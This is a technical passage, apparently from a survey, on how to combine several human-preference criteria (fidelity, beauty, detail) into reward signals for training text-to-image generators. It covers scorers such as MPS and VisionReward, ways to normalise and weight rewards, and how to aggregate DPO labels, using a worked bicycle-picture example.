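| MPS without the mask | 73.0% | 71.8% | 58.8% | 74.1% |
| Four separately trained MPS models | 79.7% | 80.5% | 76.8% | 73.5% |
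| MPS | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.2% | 74.2% |

Each of the two stand-ins scores within about a point of MPS on its own criterion. Neither works well for detail, where MPS scores more than 20 points higher.

Adding the mask raised accuracy on detail from 58.8% to 85.2% but made almost no difference on overall quality. The gain on detail overstates the value of masking words, because without the mask the network has no input that names the criterion and must give an image the same score for all of them. Separate models, each trained on one criterion, are a fairer comparison. They did worse than the shared network by 8 points on detail and 3 to 4 points on alignment and aesthetics. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to the fact that joint training can use more annotations.

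Zhang and colleagues conclude that not all the criteria are strongly correlated, but they do not report correlations between people's judgements on different criteria. The model accuracies they report still set a minimum for how often two criteria have different winners. If the same image won on alignment and overall in every pair, CLIP would be equally accurate on both. It is 19 points more accurate on alignment, so, leaving ties aside, the winners must differ in at least 19% of pairs. By the same argument, the winners differ in at least 21% of pairs for alignment and detail (from CLIP's accuracies) and at least 22% for aesthetics and detail (from the aesthetic predictor's). Pairs like the bicycle pair are therefore common in this dataset.

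### VisionReward's checklist

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaces ratings with a checklist. For images, the checklist has 61 yes-or-no questions under five headings: alignment, composition, quality, fidelity, and safety and emotion. "Fidelity" here means realistic details and correct faces, hands and bodies. Only one question, under alignment, is about whether the image matches the prompt.

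To write the questions, they divided the headings into 18 narrower aspects and gave most of them a scale of graded options. The options for clarity, for instance, are very clear, clear, ordinary, blurry and completely blurry. They wrote one yes-or-no question for each boundary between neighbouring options, so clarity has four. These are whether the image is very clear, whether it is at least clear, whether it is better than blurry, and whether it is better than completely blurry. An ordinary image gets a no to the first two and a yes to the last two. Each question covers only one boundary, and the number of yes answers gives the grade.

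Trained annotators labelled 48,000 images, drawn equally from ImageReward's data, Pick-a-Pic and the HPSv2 data, and gave about 3 million answers. Their instructions had more than ten examples for each judgement, and their yes-or-no answers were consistent 89.3% of the time.

Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned CogVLM2, a vision-language model, to answer one question at a time about an image. Nearly every image would get a yes to some questions, so they selected roughly equal numbers of yes and no examples for each question, which left 97,680 examples for training. They used a separate existing model, VQAScore, for the alignment question.

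They tested the fine-tuned model on 1,364 questions, after merging neighbouring grades to make the answers more distinct:

| Model | Composition | Quality | Fidelity | Safety and emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM2 before fine-tuning | 65.8% | 67.1% | 53.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.1% | 62.7% | 61.9% | 70.1% |
| VisionReward | 78.8% | 81.1% | 80.9% | 83.9% |

Accuracy on the original questions varies much more. On a separate set of 1,209 images, the model was right 99.7% of the time about whether an image was empty, which is easy if hardly any are. It was right 62% of the time about whether the image was clear, 58% about whether a face had errors, and only 26% about whether hands were "essentially correct". The opposite answer about hands would have been right about three times in four.

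The model's answers within one aspect are at least 97.9% consistent under all four headings in the table, so it seldom labels an image very clear and also labels it not clear. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, because a model can misjudge hands in the same way each time.

VisionReward scores each criterion by adding up weighted yes answers, with weights fitted to people's overall choices. A high score for composition therefore means that the answers about composition raise the predicted chance that people prefer the image overall. People asked only about composition might choose differently, so this score is not a Bradley-Terry score for composition.

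Xu and colleagues also tested how well the models predict overall preference on 500 new pairs of SDXL images. Excluding ties, VisionReward picked the preferred image 59.5% of the time, PickScore 57.6% and MPS 50.7%, which is about chance. MPS had reached 83.5% on the HPSv2 test pairs, so its accuracy depends heavily on the kind of images.

### General liking leaks into the criteria

People asked to judge an image on one criterion may still be influenced by others. In psychology, the halo effect is the tendency to credit attractive people with other good qualities. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) looks for a similar effect in judgements of images.

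Mannering and colleagues asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces by either "image fidelity/quality" or "aesthetic preference", and then to rate how attractive each face was. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs. The researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set, to keep fidelity roughly equal. Under both instructions, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetics). The effect was larger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028), so asking about fidelity reduced the influence of attractiveness but didn't remove it. Real photographs can still differ in focus and lighting, which might affect both answers.

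Mannering and colleagues simulated a ranking that matched attractive generated faces (average attractiveness rating 68 out of 100) against less attractive real ones (34). Even on fidelity, the generated faces finished 117 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 66% of comparisons. Attractiveness may not explain the whole lead, because the most attractive generated faces may also be the best made.

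Scorers trained on human choices show the same tendency. When Mannering and colleagues edited photographs to make faces more or less attractive, the strength of the edit correlated with the score at 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. The correlation was 0.30 for ImageReward, whose annotators' instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. The edits could also have changed image quality, but HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness on unedited photographs too, at 0.35.

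Leakage could make the fitted fidelity gap too small in the bicycle example. Suppose one in ten of the people asked about fidelity instead answered which image was more beautiful, and chose A 40% of the time. For A to get 90% of all the fidelity votes, the others must have chosen it 95.6% of the time. The true fidelity gap would then be 3.07, but the fitted gap would be only 2.20.

Automated judges have a similar problem. In *An Evolutionary Agentic Approach for Open-ended Image Quality Perception*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gave 4 or higher to images that people had rated 3 or lower out of 5 on the same criterion. They tested six unusual criteria, including correct lettering, consistent lighting and "tactile satisfaction", or how pleasant a surface looks to touch. A vision-language model that scored the images directly gave 4 or higher to 44.4% of these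 images, and to 58.8% on tactile satisfaction.

Their own system, PACE, breaks the criterion into visible features, writes questions about them and combines the answers. It reduced the overall rate to 8.6%, but part of that reduction may come from its use of two images with human ratings to set the range of its scores. A model that gives every image a high score also has a high rate, even with no leakage. Rank correlation with human ratings does not depend on the range of scores, and it rose from an average of 0.50 with direct scoring by the same vision-language model to 0.67 with PACE. For consistent lighting, the correlation was still only 0.20.

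### Overlapping criteria count one quality twice

The definitions of criteria can also overlap. In MHP, "clarity" belongs to aesthetics, while a "blurry overall view" counts against detail quality, so a sharper picture can win on both. Suppose that sharper focus accounts for 0.3 of B's lead in beauty and 0.3 of its lead in detail. Adding the two leads gives 0.41 + 0.85 = 1.26, of which 0.6 comes from focus. Counting focus once would give 0.96.

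In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) examined how criteria overlap by collecting judgements of the same image pairs on six criteria and overall quality. More than 40 AI researchers compared images from 14 generators on a five-step scale. Overall judgements correlated strongly with every criterion except whether the requested objects were present. That criterion correlated strongly with composition, which here means the position and direction of objects. Correlations were weaker between aesthetics and style, and between anatomy and visual artefacts.

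GPT-4o's judgements on the same pairs were much less correlated across criteria than people's. Replacing people with a model can therefore change how much the criteria overlap, as well as how accurate each judgement is. GPT-4o's judgements were also noisy, and noise alone weakens correlations between criteria. Their correlation with people's judgements ranged from 0.34 on style to 0.50 on objects.

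Parthasarathy and colleagues had only one person judge each pair, so their data can't separate two possible causes of the correlations. Images with good anatomy may really have fewer artefacts, or a rater who likes an image may favour it on every criterion. Asking different people about different criteria would remove the second cause where it comes from one rater's taste, but not where everyone shares the same bias. A developer could detect a shared bias by varying the beauty of an image while keeping its content fixed, and checking whether the votes on fidelity change.

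VisionReward's questions also overlap. Xu and colleagues found that, because the answers are correlated with each other, some received negative weights even though they were associated with an image being chosen.

None of these correlations can be calculated when people judge each criterion on different prompts. TASTE used a separate set of 80 prompts for each criterion, so no pair has votes on both colour harmony and typography. Bradley and Davidson's model for several attributes also needs votes on different criteria for the same pair, because its correlation parameters describe how those votes are related. Average results for each generator are a poor substitute, because a newer generator may be better than an older one at both beauty and fidelity even if the more beautiful of two images for the same prompt is usually the less faithful one.

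A developer could use trained scorers to fill in the missing judgements. But if one network scores both criteria, part of any correlation between the two scores may come from the features they share.

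## Put the criterion scores on one scale and weight them

Most training methods need a single number per image, so a developer with a score for each criterion has to combine them. The simplest way is to add them up. In the bicycle pair, A's margins are +2.20 on fidelity, -0.41 on beauty and -0.85 on detail:

2.20 - 0.41 - 0.85 = 0.94

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of 0.94 predicts that 72% of people will choose A. Only 45% chose A in the overall vote, so the sum predicts the wrong winner.

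### Why the scores do not add up

Like any Bradley-Terry margin, each of these margins measures how much people agree, not how much they care about the criterion. Fidelity dominates the sum because almost everyone can see that the door is green.

Suppose the developer hires trained inspectors to judge detail, and 95% of them choose B. The margin on detail becomes -2.94 and the sum becomes -1.15, which predicts that B wins 76% of the overall vote. The prediction changes even though the images are the same and the public cares no more about detail than before.

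Scores from different models also come in different units. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines three scorers: MPS for general preference, VQAscore for fidelity and VILA for beauty. VQAscore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes, and VILA predicts a rating from 1 to 10. Images from the generator SDXL average 11.30 on MPS, 0.826 on VQAscore and 5.953 on VILA.

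The averages cancel when two images share a prompt, but the difference in spread remains. The VQAscores of two images can differ by at most 1, so in a raw sum a one-point lead in beauty offsets the largest possible lead in fidelity. When Lee and colleagues tuned SDXL on all three scores, the averages rose by 0.36, 0.013 and 0.39.

Some developers rescale every score to run from 0 to 1. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) does this with scores from a test of lettering and a test of the objects in the picture, then averages the two. Rescaling works less well for a score that uses only a small part of its range. *Scaling Multi-Reference Image Generation with Dynamic Reward Optimization* (2026) reports that similarity scores from CLIP and a related network, SigLIPv2, stay close together even when the images differ substantially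 in quality, so it stretches the scores before training on them.

### Standardise each score

Standardising gives every score the same spread:

standardised score = (score - mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the generator makes a third picture of the bicycle, C, with a blue-green door and dull colours. The scores below are invented, but the gaps between A and B match the votes. The zero point of each column is arbitrary.

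| Image | Fidelity | Beauty | Detail | Sum | Sum after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.20 | 0 | 0 | 2.20 | 0.52 |
| B | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| C | 1.10 | -0.41 | 0 | 0.69 | -1.93 |

Standardising moves B from second place to first. The standard deviation is 0.90 for fidelity and 0.33 for beauty, so a raw gap of 1 in beauty now counts 2.7 times as much as a raw gap of 1 in fidelity. The developer has in effect weighted the criteria without asking anyone how much each one matters.

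The new order agrees with the overall vote only by luck. If C scored -2 on both beauty and detail, those two columns would have a larger spread and so a smaller weight, and A would lead B by 2.05 to 0.70. If only A and B are compared, every standardised score is +1 or -1, so B wins by two criteria to one, however wide the gaps are.

Calculating the standard deviation over thousands of images makes the weights more stable. But if the images come from many prompts, part of the standard deviation comes from the arbitrary constant in each prompt's Bradley-Terry scores. A developer can avoid this by calculating the standard deviation within each prompt and averaging it over prompts.

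### Convert scores to win rates

Lee and colleagues replace each score with a calibrated win rate, the average probability that an image beats the other samples for its prompt. For image i among N samples,

R_ca(i) = 1/(N - 1) × sum over the other images j of sigmoid(score i - score j)

On fidelity, A beats B with a probability of 0.90 and C with a probability of 0.75, so its calibrated win rate is 0.825. The same calculation for every image and criterion gives:

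| Image | Fidelity | Beauty | Detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.825 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.575 |
| B | 0.175 | 0.646 | 0.700 | 0.507 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.354 | 0.400 | 0.418 |

Each column of win rates now lies between 0 and 1 and averages one half. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the win rates. A large lead also counts for less than it does in a raw sum, because no win rate can exceed 1. Lee and colleagues calculate the rates from 16 images per prompt and weight the criteria equally.

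Equal weighting again puts A first, which contradicts the overall vote. A win rate still measures agreement, so it puts the criteria in a common unit but doesn't show how much each one matters. A sample's win rate also depends on the other samples. If C were as faithful as A, A's win rate on fidelity would fall to 0.70.

The formula also needs scores that behave like Bradley-Terry utilities, and VQAscore and VILA were not trained that way. The supplement to *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* gives the conversions. For VILA, it applies the logistic function to the difference in ratings, so a lead of one point always means a 73% chance of winning. For VQAscore, with s and s' as the scores of the two images, it uses

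P(first image beats second) = s^k / (s^k + s'^k)

and sets k to 1, which Lee and colleagues found to work well. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 then give the more faithful image a 60% chance of winning. With k = 5, the chance would be 88%. A clear difference in fidelity can therefore count for less than one point of beauty, depending on a constant that nobody fitted to human votes. Fitting k, and a similar factor for VILA, to a few hundred comparisons on each criterion would remove this arbitrariness.

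### Stop rewarding a criterion that is already satisfied

In a sum of Bradley-Terry scores, an excellent result on one criterion can hide a failure on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, address this problem for chatbots. For each criterion, they choose a reference answer that is good enough, and transform the score to

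transformed score = log sigmoid(score - reference score)

The sigmoid is the probability that people prefer the answer to the reference. Far below the reference, the transformed score rises almost one for one with the original. Above the reference, it levels off toward zero, so training gains little from improving the criterion further.

One of their examples compares two answers that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. If the penalty for leaving the reference model has a strength of 1, training on raw scores multiplies the ratio of the better answer's probability to the other's by about 10. Training on the transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01.

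The sum of the transformed scores is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. If the judgements are independent, that product is the probability that the answer is good on every criterion. Suppose one answer beats its references with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 on two criteria, and another with 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores have the same sum, but the products are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed sum favours the more balanced answer.

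With C as the reference for the bicycle, the products are:

- A: 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.225
- B: 0.25 × 0.69 × 0.70 = 0.121

A leads because B falls short on fidelity. This result makes sense if every picture should be acceptable on all three criteria, but it does not predict the overall vote, which B won.

The choice of references also implicitly weights the criteria. If the fidelity reference were so poor that 95% of people would choose even B over it, both images would score high on fidelity. The products would then be 0.30 for A and 0.46 for B, reversing their order. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues suggest setting the reference at the 85th percentile of the untuned model's own samples. For chatbot harmlessness, they used variations on a standard refusal, but the equivalent for an image is less obvious.

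Criteria for judging images are probably not independent. Some overlap, such as beauty and detail, so the same defect counts twice, as it does in a raw sum.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small language model to be both helpful and harmless. The transformed sum gave better results than the raw sum at every penalty strength they tried, as measured by a separate evaluator model. They did not test image generators.

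### Normalise each reward during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the scale of the scores matters again at every update. The usual method for image generators, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the average score for the prompt from each image's score, as in the earlier example with four bicycle pictures. The result is the image's advantage, which is its weight in the update. According to *CANDOR* (2026), Flow-GRPO, a version for flow-matching generators, also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the whole batch.

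The simplest way to combine several rewards is to add them and normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can discard the size of the difference between images. Suppose the generator makes two images, and two pass-or-fail tests check whether the bicycle is red and whether the door is blue. One image fails both tests. Whether the other passes one test or both, dividing by the standard deviation within the pair gives advantages of -0.71 and 0.71.

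GDPO normalises each reward separately and adds the results. Passing both tests then gives an advantage of 1.41, twice the advantage for passing one. Finally, GDPO normalises the sum over the batch so that it doesn't grow as the developer adds rewards.

Another of Liu, Dong and colleagues' examples is less convincing. Three outputs score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. They state that GDPO would give nonzero advantages. Each reward's advantages are nonzero, but the two sets are exact opposites and cancel in an equally weighted sum.

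*BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, proves more generally that adding rewards before normalising gives the same signal to any two outputs with the same weighted total. This is a defect only if the developer wants to treat those outputs differently. Normalising each reward separately also produces one number per output. The main difference is that the weights then change with the spread of each reward, so a criterion on which the outputs barely differ gets a larger weight.

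Dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's scores can amplify noise. Four images with beauty scores of 5.01, 5.00, 5.00 and 4.99 get the same standardised scores as four images with 7, 5, 5 and 3. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) finds that scorers often give similar images for one prompt nearly identical scores, and that normalising within the prompt then makes training follow trivial differences. It uses a reward based on pairwise preferences instead. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) also traces badly calibrated advantages to this division, and recommends dropping prompts whose images all score about the same. When each criterion is normalised separately, the problem can affect any one of them even if the others vary widely. Using the batch's standard deviation instead of the prompt's reduces the problem.

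Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, apply separate normalisation to FLUX.2 dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters. They combine three rewards:

- a Bradley-Terry score for overall preference, trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where people compare generators
- the share of a checklist of requested content that the image satisfies
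- the share of a second checklist, on avoiding unwanted additions, that it satisfies

They divide each reward by its standard deviation in the batch and set every weight to 1. An automated judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the tuned generator's images with the untuned one's on 1,000 prompts:

| Rewards used in training | Win rate against the untuned generator |
|---|---|
| Requested content only | 36.6% |
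| Overall preference only | 50.7% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% |
| All three | 64.2% |

People on Arena's public leaderboard also preferred the version trained on all three, which gained 57 Elo points. Combining the rewards clearly helped, but Ban and colleagues did not compare the same rewards with and without normalisation, so the experiments do not show how much normalising contributed. They also trained with a single random seed and reported the best of five checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts.

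*PromptRL* (2026) assigns each training prompt one reward, such as PickScore or a test of lettering, instead of adding rewards together. It normalises the results separately for each kind of reward. The developer no longer sets coefficients, but the share of prompts assigned to each reward partly replaces them. No update compares two images on both fidelity and beauty, so training never directly settles whether A or B is better overall.

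### Learn the weights from overall choices

None of these conversions uses the overall vote, which is the only evidence in the bicycle example of how people trade the criteria off. A logistic regression can estimate the weights from such votes:

P(A beats B overall) = sigmoid(w₁ × fidelity margin + w₂ × beauty margin + w₃ × detail margin)

The regression finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. This minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, with a weighted sum of the criterion scores as the score. The criteria can use different units because each weight converts one unit of its criterion into log-odds. If a developer divides all the beauty scores by 10, the fitted beauty weight becomes ten times larger and the predictions stay the same.

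One pair is not enough to determine the weights, because all four sets of weights below reproduce the 45% vote for A. The last column gives each set's prediction for a different pair, in which one image scores 2.20 higher on fidelity and the two score the same on beauty and detail.

| Fidelity weight | Beauty weight | Detail weight | Share for A | Share for the more faithful image in the other pair |
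|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.54 | 45% | 66% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 45% | 50% |
| 0.48 | 1 | 1 | 45% | 74% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.35 | 45% | 90% |

Each pair gives one equation, so fitting three weights requires at least three pairs with linearly independent margins. Real votes are noisy, so a reliable fit requires many more pairs. If beauty and detail always rise and fall together, even a large dataset determines only their combined weight.

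VisionReward, the checklist-based scorer, learns its weights this way. Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, and the regression uses the differences between the two images' answers. Xu and colleagues fitted it to 44,000 pairs, 24,000 from the HPSv2 data and 20,000 from ImageReward's.

Because overlapping questions can get negative weights, their algorithm sets these to zero after each pass and repeats the fit until the weights stop changing. It also leaves out five questions that only record whether something is present, such as a face. Of the other 55 listed questions, 27 ended with a weight of zero. The table shows some of the results, with each answer's rank correlation with human preference:

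| Question, shortened | Weight | Correlation with preference |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image show the prompt? | 2.354 | 0.297 |
| Is it not empty? | 0.583 | 0.205 |
| Is it not monotonous? | 0.211 | 0.271 |
| Does it avoid being fragmented? | 0.115 | 0.288 |
| Does it avoid being blurry? | 0.065 | 0.284 |
| Does it avoid very coarse details? | 0 | 0.247 |
| Are the light and shadows very beautiful? | 0 | -0.055 |

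The weight on matching the prompt is larger than the sum of all the other weights, which is 2.244. Yet this answer correlates with preference barely more than the one about fragmentation, whose weight is 20 times smaller. Many questions about visual quality overlap, so the weight is split among them, while only one question is about the prompt. People may still care about coarse details despite their weight of zero, because other answers may already provide the same information.

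The size of a weight may also reflect the units of its criterion. The answer about the prompt comes from VQAscore, and if the regression used its probability directly, most differences would be well below 1 and would need a large weight to have much effect. The weight on "not empty" has little influence if almost no images are empty. A developer can compare the importance of two criteria by multiplying each weight by the typical difference between two images on that criterion.

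The weighted checklist predicted 81.7% of choices in the HPSv2 test set, compared with 83.3% for HPSv2 and 83.5% for MPS. A simple sum thus comes within two points of both scorers, and the reasons for its scores are much easier to inspect. It also needs few overall votes. Accuracy was 77.6% with 200 training pairs and 80.6% with 1,000, and it stopped improving at 81.3% with 4,000. Training the model that answers the questions takes far more resources.

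*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) learns both the criteria and their weights from as few as 256 preference pairs. It generates written criteria, fits a sparse logistic regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then proposes new criteria based on the pairs that are hard to rank with the current set. The scores' units matter in this regression because a score with a small range needs a large weight, which the penalty discourages. Standardising the scores first avoids this problem.

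### What a fixed weighted sum cannot express

Even with well-fitted weights, a high enough score on one criterion can offset any failure on another. With weights of 0.3 on fidelity and 1 on beauty, B's deficit of 2.20 on fidelity puts it 0.66 behind in the weighted total, and a lead of 0.66 on beauty makes up for it. But a customer who needs a blue door might reject every picture with a green one. The developer could raise the weight on fidelity until no likely lead in beauty could offset the wrong door, but then a trivial difference in fidelity between two acceptable pictures would also count for too much.

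A threshold works better for this. Liu, Dong and colleagues recommend counting an easier reward only if a more important one reaches a set level, because a model often improves the easiest reward even when another has a larger weight. In the bicycle example, beauty would not count unless the door was blue.

Ban and colleagues use a veto against garbled lettering and a drift toward photographic style, two faults that appeared during training. If a detector finds either fault, a positive preference reward becomes zero and a negative one stays the same. Images get no extra reward for avoiding the faults. With this veto, the tuned generator won 63.5% of comparisons with the untuned one, versus 52.6% when the detectors' results were added to the reward. When PickScore supplied the preference reward, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%.

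A veto was therefore a much better way to use the detectors than addition, but it did not raise the overall win rate, since the version without detectors had won 64.2%. The veto also has no effect on a prompt's images if they all score below the batch average, because "positive" here means above that average. This can happen because the batch contains many prompts, and Bradley-Terry scores are not comparable between prompts.

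Multiplying the criterion scores is a softer form of veto. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) rewards a generator for covering a range of colours, and multiplies each colour score by PickScore to discourage poor images. Multiplication requires scores with a meaningful zero, and Bradley-Terry scores don't have one. Suppose two images have colour scores of 0.8 and 0.5 and preference scores of 1 and 2. The products are 0.8 and 1.0, so the second image scores higher. Adding 5 to both preference scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged, but the products become 4.8 and 3.5, so the first image now scores higher.

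Fixed weights also do not adjust to the prompt. Lee and colleagues note that the best weights may depend on the input and that developers often choose weights by rules of thumb. In Ban and colleagues' example, a prompt asks for a country road in an Impressionist style. Adding a woman or some flowers is reasonable there but would be an error in a picture that must follow a strict description.

Their system uses a language model to label each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and applies the reward for avoiding additions only to strict prompts. This raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2%, and from 52.0% to 58.1% with PickScore. Under a second automated judge, GPT-5.4, the win rate barely changed in the first case (55.6% to 56.2%) but rose from 49.9% to 61.1% with PickScore. A developer with enough overall votes could instead fit separate weights for each type of prompt.

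The last limitation concerns balanced images. Suppose a prompt has three possible pictures, with these scores:

| Picture | Fidelity | Beauty |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate but plain | 3 | 0 |
| Beautiful but inaccurate | 0 | 3 |
| Balanced | 1.2 | 1.2 |

No picture beats another on both criteria, so all three are on the Pareto frontier. If the two weights add up to 1, the balanced picture's weighted score is always 1.2, while the better of the other two scores at least 1.5. No choice of weights puts the balanced picture first, because it lies below the straight line between the other two, where the frontier is not convex. If the balanced picture scored 1.8 on both criteria, it would win for any fidelity weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

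A curved rule can select the balanced picture. With a reference score of 1 on each criterion, the log-sigmoid method gives that picture a 0.30 probability of being good on both, and each of the others 0.24. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also argues that weighted sums take a lot of effort to tune and cannot balance conflicting goals well. The paper uses the Pareto frontier to guide training instead, and warns that aiming at one common target can encourage reward hacking when the rewards have different upper limits.

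How much this matters depends on whether the developer cares about averages or single pictures. A generator that makes the two extreme pictures equally often averages 1.5 on both criteria, which is better than making the balanced one every time, but each user would receive a picture that fails on one criterion. The penalty for moving away from the reference model reduces the effect. If the reference model makes all three pictures equally often and both weights are 0.5, the best generator makes the balanced picture 27% of the time with β = 1 and 2% with β = 0.1.

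## Make one training label when criteria disagree

Diffusion-DPO requires only one label per pair, identifying the winning image. When different images win on different criteria, as in the bicycle pair, the developer has to combine the separate judgements into one label or leave the pair out.

### What one label teaches the generator

If the developer labels B the winner, training raises the implicit reward of B as a whole and lowers that of A. The label doesn't record that B won for its beauty, so training also makes a green door more likely for this prompt and a blue one less likely.

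A simplified model shows how large the unwanted part can be. Suppose the implicit reward is a weighted sum of fidelity, beauty and detail, and each update changes a weight in proportion to the winner's lead on that criterion. The gradient starts at a size of 0.5, so with a step size of 1 the first update changes the weights by

- fidelity: 0.5 × (-2.20) = -1.10
- beauty: 0.5 × 0.41 = +0.20
- detail: 0.5 × 0.85 = +0.42

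The update lowers the weight on fidelity by more than it raises the other two weights combined. A real generator doesn't have a list of weights like this, but it also learns from every difference between the images, including those where the winner is worse.

Other pairs can undo the damage. For example, if two images are equally beautiful and detailed, and the winner leads by 2.20 on fidelity, the first update adds 1.10 to the fidelity weight. The effect of training therefore depends on how winners and losers differ on average across the dataset. Xu and colleagues measured these differences on 18 aspects in 10,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs, using their checklist-based scorer, VisionReward. They found biases on several aspects, both in the human choices and in the images that SDXL made after Diffusion-DPO training on that dataset.

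The damage is clearest when the label leaves out a criterion. Lee and colleagues tuned SDXL with the Diffusion-DPO loss on pairs labelled by VILA, which rates beauty without using the prompt. The tuned generator scored higher than the untuned one on beauty for 81.8% of prompts, but on fidelity for only 46.4%.

### Four rules for the bicycle pair

| Rule | Calculation | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of criteria | A wins on fidelity, B on beauty and detail | B |
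| Sum of margins | 2.20 - 0.41 - 0.85 = 0.94 | A |
| Average of A's vote shares | (90% + 40% + 30%)/3 = 53% | A |
| Dominance | Neither image is at least as good on every criterion | None, so the developer discards the pair |

The majority rule picks B, which also won the overall vote with 55%, but they agree only by luck. The rule gives a 60% vote on beauty the same influence as a 90% vote on fidelity. Its result also depends on how the developer divides the criteria. If beauty and detail were a single criterion, visual quality, the result would be a 1-1 tie.

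The sum and the average both choose A, but a lopsided vote on one criterion can move the sum more. If 99% of people chose A on fidelity, the sum would rise to 3.34, which predicts that A wins 97% of the overall vote. The average would rise only to 56%, because no criterion can contribute more than a third of the total. None of the four rules uses the overall vote.

### Adding one loss per criterion gives a soft label

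If a reward model has a separate score for each criterion, a developer can add up one loss per criterion instead of choosing an overall winner, because each loss changes its own score. This doesn't work for Diffusion-DPO, because a generator has only one implicit reward per image, so the same margin appears in every loss.

Let m be the scaled margin in the Diffusion-DPO loss, with B counted as the winner, and let the weights of the criteria add up to 1. For a criterion that B wins, the loss is -log sigmoid(m), and for one that A wins, it is -log sigmoid(-m). If q is the total weight of the criteria that B wins, the sum is

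loss = -q × log sigmoid(m) - (1 - q) × log sigmoid(-m)

This is the soft-label loss for a pair in which a share q of judges chose B, so it is lowest at

m = ln(q/(1 - q))

If B wins two of three equally weighted criteria, q is 2/3 and the best margin is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The generator learns to favour B moderately, but it does not learn that B was better on beauty and A on fidelity, because the sum does not contain that information.

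The same derivation works if the developer uses each criterion's vote shares instead of its winner. Then q is B's average share, 47%, and the best margin is -0.13, slightly in favour of A. Adding the losses is therefore equivalent to averaging the vote shares.

Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *BalancedDPO*, argue for a majority vote instead. They claim that when two criteria disagree, the gradients of their losses cancel and training stalls. With equal weights, the gradients do cancel at a margin of zero, but the loss is also lowest there, because the best prediction for an even split is 50%. Voting does not resolve their example either, because the two criteria produce a tie.

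Their formula for the summed gradient also contains a mistake. It leaves out the sign of each criterion's preference inside the sigmoid, which makes adding the losses look like a weaker version of voting at every margin. With the sign restored, the two methods behave differently. This table assumes that B wins two of three equally weighted criteria, and a negative gradient means that training widens B's lead:

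| B's margin | Gradient with the majority label | Gradient with the three losses averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.50 | -0.17 |
| 0.69 | -0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | -0.12 | +0.21 |

The majority label gives a larger gradient at the start of training, but it treats a 2-1 split as unanimous, so the loss sets no upper limit on the margin between the two images' scores.

### Majority votes can form a cycle

Tamboli and colleagues also defend voting with two principles from election theory. The image that wins the pairwise comparison is chosen, and other images do not affect the result for that pair. Both principles hold for a single pair, but the results for several pairs may form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

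Suppose the generator makes another bicycle picture, D, with a turquoise door, ugly colours and extremely fine detail. The three criteria rank the pictures as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | A | D | B |
| Beauty | B | A | D |
| Detail | D | B | A |

B beats A on beauty and detail, A beats D on fidelity and beauty, and D beats B on fidelity and detail. No single score can fit all three labels. If a developer trains on all three pairs equally often, each picture wins once and loses once, so at the start of training the pushes on its implicit reward cancel across the three pairs, rather than within one pair as they would without voting.

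Averaging the vote shares can also produce a cycle. If the votes on each criterion are nearly unanimous, each picture beats the next with an average share of about two thirds. Adding up scores never produces a cycle, because each picture has a single total. Dominance never produces one either, but here it discards all three pairs.

BalancedDPO has four voters, which makes cycles of three images less likely. Each voter's ranking can match at most two of the three pairwise preferences in a cycle, so four rankings give at most eight matching votes. Clear majorities on all three pairs would need three votes each, or nine in total, so a cycle can occur only if at least one pair is tied.

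### BalancedDPO: a vote among four scorers

Tamboli and colleagues take image pairs from Pick-a-Pic and replace the human choices with votes from four scorers: HPS (the Human Preference Score), CLIP, PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor. The image with more votes becomes the winner. HPS and PickScore both estimate overall preference, so it counts for two of the four votes. The method allows weighted votes, but the experiments use equal ones.

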